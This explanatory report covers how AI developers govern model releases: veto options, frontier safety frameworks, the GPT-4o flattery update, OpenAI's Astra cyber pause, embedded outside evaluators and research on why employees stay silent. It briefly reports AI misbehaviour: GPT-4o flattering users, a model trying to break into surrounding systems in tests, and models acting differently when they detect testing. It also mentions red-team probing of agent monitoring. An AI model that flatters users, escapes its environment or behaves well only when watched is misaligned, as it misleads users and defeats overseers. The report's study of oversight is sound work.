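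Sign-off also gives the signer a reason to be too careful. Colleagues will remember if she approves a harmful product, but hardly anyone will notice if customers wait an extra month for a good one. Product teams may test less thoroughly because her signature makes her partly responsible for any fault.

An absolute veto over releases is only as strong as its holder's position. A chief executive who sets the holder's pay or can replace her can use that power to get a release approved. An absolute veto also means that nobody can overrule the holder when she is wrong.

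For everyday harms, the veto with a written override seems the best of the four options, because it delays only disputed projects and requires a named person to accept the risk. This is a judgement, as no controlled study appears to have compared them. The board should see how often executives override objections, because ten overrides in a year would mean that the veto had become merely advisory. For catastrophic risks, only the directors should be able to lift the block, not an executive with a launch date to meet.

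### Decision paths at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (April 2025), sets out who decides on a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, judges whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and recommends safeguards, but it cannot overrule management. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and only the board can reverse it.

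The newsletter Obsolete reported in 2025 that the advisory group's chair serves a one-year term, which OpenAI said would combine continuity with fresh perspectives. But a chair who will soon need another job in the company may hesitate to annoy its executives. The framework did not name the group's members. One former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

The board committee has become more independent since OpenAI created it in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was an original member, so he would have helped review his own decisions. By September he had left, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreement with California's attorney general confirmed that the committee could halt a release.

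Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, both had to sign off on decisions about whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Jared Kaplan, who became the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he had a large stake in the models he was judging.

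Anthropic set up the Trust to elect a majority of the company's directors, and the Trust's members have no financial interest in the company. This gives the Trust a lot of influence over who runs Anthropic but little over a particular launch. The Trust can also ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report.

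Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework listed three councils, two at DeepMind and one at Google, that might approve the response when a model reached a warning level. Under the September 2025 version, the company can release a model that has reached one of the framework's critical levels only after a governance body accepts its safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. On paper, this gives the governance body more power than OpenAI's committee, which gives advice. But outsiders cannot tell from the framework how the councils vote or whether a senior Google executive can overrule them.

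### What the written frameworks leave out

The most detailed comparison of these documents comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

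The median score for risk governance, which covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit and board oversight, was 20%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 75% if it copied the best practice any of the 12 had adopted on each governance criterion. This gap of 55 percentage points was the largest in the study. Closing it needs no scientific breakthrough, because at least one competitor has already written down each of the better commitments.

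Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a post in detail. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision or who could veto it. Several assessed risk relative to what competitors were doing. OpenAI's, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every developer had such a clause, one release of this kind could lead all of them to lower their requirements.

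These scores are for documents, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. The researchers recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some of the scoring was subjective. They also used a benchmark that SaferAI's staff had helped develop. Anthropic's 34% is therefore best read as a measure of how closely its document matches SaferAI's ideal.

Some of the scores are also out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy, dropping a promise to hold back any model whose safeguards were not ready in advance and adding regular risk reports. This left the company less bound by its own rules but gave outsiders more to check. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would change its framework too.

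The law may not push companies towards clearer promises. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A company's lawyers will probably prefer a promise to pause "as appropriate" to a firm promise to pause, because the vague promise is almost impossible to break, while a prosecutor could prove a breach of the firm one.

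### The GPT-4 test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve such releases, but it had not reviewed this one. When the New York Times asked about the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that it had, and said the safety board had approved the test afterwards.

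Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that OpenAI's directors learned of the missed review when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway to ask about it. They had just finished a six-hour meeting in which no executive had mentioned it. Around the same time, according to Hagey, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found approval for only one.

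The joint board apparently had the right to approve releases, but Microsoft's engineers could launch without its approval. A company can prevent this by setting up its release software to block any model without a recorded approval. Directors also need a way to check what executives tell them, and in this case they had little besides Toner's persistence and a chance conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

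On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI published an unusually candid account of the decision. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, so the testers had no measurement to weigh against the good results. The company released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

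The trial was unlikely to show whether the update was good, because people often enjoy flattery and the update's flattery probably raised its scores. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that did not depend on what users liked, but OpenAI gave them less weight because they weren't based on measurements.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the other measurements looked good. This is sensible but hard to apply, because expert testers may feel uneasy about many models that turn out to be fine, and a company that blocked a launch every time would release very little. A less disruptive rule would let testers delay a launch but not block it. For instance, if two testers independently reported the same concern, the launch could wait three days while someone designed a test for it.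 A test of a few dozen conversations in which users proposed bad ideas would probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery.

### OpenAI's slowdown over Astra

The Astra case is the best public example of a written threshold slowing down a frontier developer. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out that the upcoming model had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

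Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The requirement applied because the company could not rule out that Astra was dangerous, even without proof that it was. This kind of threshold is useful because proof might have taken weeks, and the people asking for a delay would have had to find it while training continued.

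OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

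The new monitoring also changed who could stop work. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the on-call safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. People several levels below the chief executive therefore have a duty to stop an expensive training run when they are unsure, without having to win an argument first.

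OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. The company had restarted the large training run four days earlier. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards now reduced the risk enough for release, with tighter limits on who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. In tests modelled on July's attack on Hugging Face, an earlier model without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

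The framework should not get all the credit for this, because the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and executives might have stopped training after that whatever their policy required. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its own safeguards were good enough, all within 25 days of the first announcement. Neither the August account of the pause nor the September post mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. Both may have done their jobs, but a reader cannot tell whether anyone independent of management examined the decision to resume.

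### What internal audit could check

Internal auditors, the third of the three lines, check the company's decision process rather than the model. For a frontier release, an auditor might compare the dates on the test results with the date of the decision, ask who approved each exception, and trace a sample of safeguards from the safety file to the running system.

Such a check might have caught a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. By the company's account, before the Hugging Face incident it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. An auditor could have found the gap in an afternoon, without knowing much about machine learning, by comparing a list of all such runs with a list of the monitored ones. Executives might not have paid to close it, however.

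An internal auditor has advantages over an outside one, because the company can show its own employee everything and the auditor can return every quarter to check whether last quarter's problems have been fixed. But the findings go to the board in private, so the public doesn't see them. A small AI company may also struggle to hire auditors who understand training runs. It could assign an engineer from an unrelated team to help its auditors, or appoint an outside firm to do the audit for the directors.

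### Why outside evaluators want to see more than the finished model

An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests a company's models or checks its safety claims. Until recently, most of this work happened shortly before release. In 2025, OpenAI gave several outside groups secure access to early versions of GPT-5, which they tested for risks such as deception and cyberattacks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a model from outside before release is not enough. A model can do serious damage inside the company months before its release, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning the model. And models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in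 a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo proposes that evaluators work inside the company with the access an employee would have. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work itself, but the Hugging Face example is hard to rebut.

Short visits of this sort have already revealed faults. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of the research group Redwood Research, had also revealed several new weaknesses.

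Giving evaluators more access also creates security risks, because an evaluator holding several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public AI models, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

Independence is harder to secure. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models. It still needs their permission to carry out assessments, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. A financial auditor or a nuclear inspector does not depend on permission in the same way. In an earlier clarification of its role, METR stressed that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

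### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's case is the fullest test so far of whether such an evaluator can be critical. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk.

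Anthropic later gave METR more access. From mid-August to late October, a small METR team studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team examined internal test scores, staff surveys and figures on staffing and training compute, and interviewed about 15 employees. On 15 October, when this work was nearly finished, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks. Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and that METR would publish its results.

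METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. He adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

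The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the August risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

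METR could say so because it had read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The public one called the speed-up significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company said the true figure could plausibly be higher, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "not yet" was technically defensible but misleading, and outsiders with only the public report could not have noticed.

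On 10 November, five days after METR's criticism, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's review may have contributed to the change, but the filing does not show whether it did, and the company was under other pressures before its listing.

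The right to publish was the weak point. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions, report that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which conclusions depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

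Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If AI is speeding up research dangerously, publishing how would make things worse. But the same information is commercially valuable, and readers cannot tell which concern led to a given deletion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of having a report at all, and suggests that Congress ask to see the full version. Confidential access for a regulator seems better than full publication, because it would let someone with legal powers check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

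Reassuringly, Anthropic gave METR more access after METR criticised it in May, and METR then criticised the company again. But this is only one company and one evaluator, and Anthropic had publicly championed outside evaluation, so shutting METR out would have been embarrassing.

### OpenAI's promise of employee-like access

Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators, and on 12 September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

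Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks closer to consultancy than to outside scrutiny.

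The access is much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

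This rule could keep out the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. An engineer who thinks her manager has misdescribed a test is unlikely to be on an approved list, and unlikely to come forward if the evaluators have to tell the company. In October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about their dealings with METR, which gave staff another reason for caution.

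*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which also set conditions on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits the findings. This right is valuable because a series of reported refusals would look bad for OpenAI.

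OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the programme falls short of what Altman promised, which is hard to dispute. Even so, the evaluators will see training data, unreleased models and monitoring records that outsiders could not see a year earlier. Their first reports will help show how much the restrictions matter.

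### Terms an ordinary company can use

The insurer could hire a testing firm for two weeks before the claims agent gets the power to refuse claims, and again after any major change, so it does not need six evaluators in its head office. The contract matters more than the length of the visit. The firm should see customers' complaints, earlier test results and the list of exceptions as well as the finished agent, and it should be able to speak to claims handlers without a manager in the room. Its fee should not depend on the result.

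The firm's report should go to a board committee and to management on the same day, so that nobody can soften it before the committee sees it. If the insurer publishes the report, it may remove customers' data and details that would help fraudsters. The firm should be free to say that the insurer removed material and whether the report's conclusions depend on it.

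## Why employees keep safety concerns to themselves

Employees decide which concerns to mention, so a testing firm can interview an insurer's claims handlers without a manager in the room and still learn nothing. Engineers and testers can also keep quiet about faults, which they often know about long before any reviewer does. Management researchers call raising a concern at work "voice" and holding one back "silence".

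Suppose a claims handler notices that the AI claims agent keeps asking customers with limited English for the same photographs. She will probably consider whether telling her manager is safe and whether it will change anything. He has promised the board savings from the agent, so he may decide that she is difficult. She also reported a similar fault in the spring and heard nothing back. These are separate problems, and a promise not to punish her or a reply to her earlier report would each address only one of them.

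### Fear and futility

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) provides the best evidence that fear and futility are separate problems. Its meta-analysis of 162 papers found that people who spoke up more were only slightly less likely to hold things back. The correlation was -0.15, where -1 would make voice and silence exact opposites. On any one issue a person either speaks or doesn't, but over a year the same employee might suggest ten improvements to a form and never mention that her manager ignores complaints.

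Voice and silence also had different predictors. According to Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the paper, people's belief that speaking up would have an effect accounted for 67% of the explained variation in voice, and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85% and that belief for only 11%.

Sherf and colleagues then followed employees for six months and found the same pattern. Speaking up or staying silent did not predict how safe or influential people felt later, which makes it less likely that the researchers had cause and effect backwards. Correlations still can't show what would happen if a company treated its staff differently. But they give companies good reason not to assume that receiving many suggestions means they are hearing about the serious problems.

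### What people withhold, and why

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) made psychological safety a standard measure of teams. Edmondson defined it as a shared belief that "the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking" and studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by discussing mistakes and asking for feedback, and teams that did so tended to perform better. The study covered only one company, and success may also make people feel safe enough to admit mistakes.

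In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes about whether and why they had kept quiet at work. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. The most common subject was the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5% of interviewees), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). One in five had kept quiet about a question of ethics or fairness.

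The employees' reasons for staying silent were often social. Thirty per cent feared a label such as "troublemaker", and 27.5% feared damaging relationships they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would be pointless, 22.5% feared punishment such as losing a job or promotion, and 20% did not want to harm someone else. A rule against retaliation therefore addresses only some of these fears, because it cannot stop colleagues from privately deciding that someone is a complainer.

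Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. A manager who hears nothing may therefore be the only person on the team who doesn't know. The percentages are rough, because the sample was small and part-time MBA students may worry about promotion more than most people, so the list of reasons is more useful.

People also keep quiet because of beliefs they have never tested. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, began with interviews at a large corporation and then used surveys to measure five such beliefs:

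- The boss will take criticism of a project personally.
- Nobody should speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Going over the boss's head is wrong.
- So is embarrassing the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages careers.

These beliefs were widespread and helped predict silence even after the researchers accounted for other explanations. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, wrote that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". A new manager who welcomes criticism may still hear very little, because the team learned its habits under someone else.

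Some of the fear is justified, though. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and finds that reporting harmed their careers in 43–57% of cases. Most had exposed serious wrongdoing under their own names, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk of querying a test result in a meeting. But employees remember the famous cases, and few hear about colleagues who raised a concern and got a polite answer.

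### Ethics staff and software engineers

Speaking up about AI is part of the job for ethics staff, yet many find it dangerous. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The interviewees' coworkers were generally friendly and agreed that ethics mattered. But executives judged teams on launches and on measures such as revenue or monthly users, and the ethics staff usually had no authority to require a change.

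An ethics worker who wanted to delay a launch had to rely on personal persuasion, and colleagues could blame them personally for the delay. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to find a problem just before or after a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Other interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who often felt a stronger duty to speak.

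Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The interviews may therefore leave out the most frightened employees, or those with nothing to complain about. Still, they suggest that companies can make objections a normal part of every project by requiring an early ethics review and giving the reviewer some authority. The few interviewees whose companies had introduced such reviews usually viewed them favourably.

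Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) report in *It's about power* that ordinary engineers face similar problems. They surveyed 115 software practitioners in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. The participants volunteered because they had ethical concerns about their work, so the study cannot show how common such concerns are, but it is better evidence of what happens when people raise them.

The scale of a concern greatly affected whether engineers raised it and how others responded. An engineer who questioned the safety calculations for a construction crane got a prompt investigation, which found a data-entry error. The same engineer objected to software that rounded down the coordinates of properties, because it would wrongly deny some homeowners insurance. The client said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him. An engineer at a payday lender thought it was pointless to object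 because his concern was the company's whole business. Employees may therefore be least likely to raise their most serious objections.

Money and immigration status also affected how easily people could object. It was easier for those with savings or no dependants, while an engineer on an American H-1B work visa might have to leave the country if he lost his job and could not quickly find another. Some participants found it harder to object to a friendly boss. One said remote work had helped him escalate a concern because it made him care less about his manager's opinion.

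Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence* summarises a review of 158 papers by Elizabeth Morrison, one of the researchers behind the 2003 interviews. It describes evidence that people speak up more as their relationship with a manager improves, but less once the two become very close. A company that relies on warm relationships to bring out bad news may therefore find that employees who are very close to their managers sometimes withhold it.

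### Pressures at frontier developers

Staff at frontier developers may receive much of their pay as shares that they get only if they stay. This can discourage them from speaking up, even though having skills that other companies want should make it easier. Suppose an engineer is due $2 million in shares over the next two years and thinks there is a 5% chance that she will lose her job if she presses a concern. Speaking up then has an expected cost of $100,000, not counting any effect on her salary or reputation. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will and that they could lose lucrative future payouts. OpenAI's former exit terms made such fears more plausible, because departing staff who would not agree to stop criticising the company risked losing even shares they had already earned.

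Shares also give the engineer's colleagues a reason to want her to keep quiet, because they may lose money if she delays a launch. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research finding that groups behave less honestly when their members share a reward, and suggests that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could have this effect.

Competition makes objections seem disloyal and useless. An employee who wants a two-month delay can expect to hear that a rival will release a similar model anyway. In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused their leaders of putting competition ahead of safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), which relays reporting by Axios.

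Belief in the company's mission could make employees more or less likely to report safety concerns. Someone who joined a developer to make AI safe has a strong reason to report a danger. But if she also thinks her employer is more careful than its rivals, she may keep quiet to avoid slowing it down or embarrassing it. This is a plausible inference, but none of the studies above tested it.

The evidence for a safety concern is also often too weak to settle an argument. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had interned at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw evidence that strong. The testers who thought GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off had the same difficulty. Employees who already believe they need solid data before speaking up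 will often stay silent, because such data often arrive after the harm has occurred.

Direct evidence from frontier developers is thin. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, describes interviews in which many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". In *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Dent (2026) reported that the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the firings might have a chilling effect on colleagues. OpenAI denies punishing them for speaking out.

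*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of harming their reputations. Similarly, 85% of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had kept quiet about something important. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but they give little reason to think that AI workers are unusually timid.

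Some employees who stay silent at work raise their concerns elsewhere. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. A company that discourages internal warnings may therefore hear them later and in public, when it has less chance to ask questions.

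### Can a team feel too safe?

Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli argued in 2023 that teams can have too much psychological safety. The worry makes most sense for routine work. If a claims handler knows that nobody will mind an error, she may stop checking that she has entered the right policy number. Teams can also spend so long inviting everyone's doubts that they never decide anything, which is a problem in a company that releases a model every few weeks.

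The usual reply is that psychological safety is meant to accompany high standards. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* stresses that Edmondson's concept does not mean permissiveness or closeness between colleagues, which can suppress disagreement. On this view, the handler should be able to report her error without being humiliated but should still have to correct it.

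This answers the objection in principle, but a manager can easily apply it badly. A team may hear "don't be afraid to report mistakes" as "mistakes don't matter", especially if the manager never follows up. The insurer could reduce this risk by never holding a prompt error report against a handler, while still counting errors the handler keeps repeating after training.

### What managers can do

Feeling powerless makes people keep quiet, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, which reports on a laboratory experiment and surveys of healthcare workers and employees in a range of industries by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* adds that this effect was much weaker when people thought their supervisor was open to input. That is encouraging, because a company can't give every junior tester power but can choose and train managers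 who listen. The findings don't show that a training course would produce such managers.

Hostility seems to have the opposite effect. SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists, summarises research associating hostile supervisors with employees speaking up less later. But Morrison found the results on leadership so varied that it was "unclear how to best advise organizational leaders". She also noted that the standard questionnaires do not cover misconduct, so much of the research concerns everyday suggestions and problems rather than the warnings a safety team most needs.

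The table separates steps with some direct evidence from those that are only advice.

| Step | Problem it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Show openness to bad news | Fear, especially among junior staff | One laboratory experiment and two surveys |
| Remove or retrain hostile managers | Fear | Hostility goes with less speaking up, but this does not test the remedy |
| Answer each concern with a decision and a reason | Futility | Advice, consistent with the meta-analysis |
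| Ask for doubts before anyone has proof | Belief that only solid data count | Advice, based on research into untested beliefs |
| Let staff report anonymously | Fear of labels and punishment | Advice, with mixed evidence on formal channels |
| Make objections part of a reviewer's job | Personal risk | Advice, based on interviews |

Simply adding another formal channel may not bring safety concerns to light. In one study that Morrison reviewed, employees with more access to channels such as suggestion boxes used them for helpful ideas but became more selective, holding back anything that might upset the group.

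If the insurer's handlers raise 40 concerns a week and each needs ten minutes, answering them all will take someone nearly a full working day. The head of claims could group duplicates and publish a short list every Friday of what people reported, what the company decided and why. Often the decision would be to do nothing. The handler who reported the fault in the spring would at least know that someone had read her message, and she could challenge the reason if it was wrong.

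## Methods for structured disagreement before a decision

A company can ask for objections as a step in making a decision, rather than wait for employees to volunteer their doubts. The table describes six ways to do this. The times are rough estimates for a decision about one product, except those for premortems, which come from published guides.

| Method | Steps | Time | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
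| Private written judgements | Each person writes down a view, a level of confidence and the main reason before anyone speaks | 5–10 minutes | The most senior person gives an opinion first |
| Devil's advocacy | One person attacks the proposal and its assumptions, and the group then revises it | 1–2 hours with preparation | Colleagues discount someone who is playing a part |
| Dialectical inquiry | One team lists the assumptions behind its plan, a second builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and after a debate they write a joint plan | Half a day | The teams split the difference |
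| Premortem | Everyone imagines that the release has failed, writes down reasons alone, then shares them and looks for remedies | 1–3 hours | The team makes a long list and keeps its plan |
| Independent fault-finding team | People who did not build the product try to make it fail | Days or weeks | The team starts too late to change anything |
| Written dissent | An objector writes a page, the decision-maker answers it in writing, and both stay with the decision | 1–2 hours | The answer is "noted" |

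### Why groups miss what their members know

Suppose three managers at the home insurer must choose between two versions of the claims agent. All three know that version A is faster. One also knows that version A misreads handwritten receipts, another that it fails on old phones, and the third that its supplier is about to raise prices. Version B is the better choice, but the group will see this only if each manager mentions the problem that the other two don't know about.

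Groups choose badly when the information pointing to the best option is split among their members, a situation psychologists call a hidden profile. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when each member had just part of it.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether disagreement helps groups make better decisions. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. One candidate was clearly the best on the full facts, but each student saw only part of the file, in which that candidate looked worse than the others. When all three students initially preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the best one. When they disagreed but all preferred wrong candidates, 12 of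 46 groups (26%) did. When they disagreed and one of them already favoured the best candidate, 26 of 42 groups (62%) did.

Disagreement helped even when nobody was right. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for unanimous groups, and brought up more of the facts. One unanimous group compared preferences, saw that they matched, and chose without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

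The researchers had to form groups around the students' existing preferences, so the assignment was not fully random. Stasser and Titus had also found no benefit from disagreement. The students had no boss in the room, and they knew that a correct answer existed. Still, eleven extra minutes is a short time for a decision that may affect thousands of customers.

Private written judgements are a quick way to find out whether a group disagrees. Before the discussion, everyone writes down whether to release the product, how likely it is to fail, and which fact matters most. The chair should ask people to share the facts first and their votes later, because groups that start with preferences tend to bargain over them and neglect the evidence. The experiment behind this advice did not test private writing, so it supports the method only indirectly. But writing takes five minutes, and it lets people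 put, on record, concerns that haven't been measured, like those of the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update. It won't help much if everyone in the room built the product and writes the same thing.

Software can do some of the chair's work. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a similar hiring task. In some groups, an AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement, without knowing which candidate was best. With the facilitator, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The facilitator did all three jobs in the same discussions, so the experiment can't show how much the arguing contributed.

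### Does an appointed critic help?

When nobody disagrees, a company can appoint a devil's advocate, and there is good evidence that this works better than having no critic. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, reports that both methods had also improved on approaches in which a group relies on expert advice without conflict.

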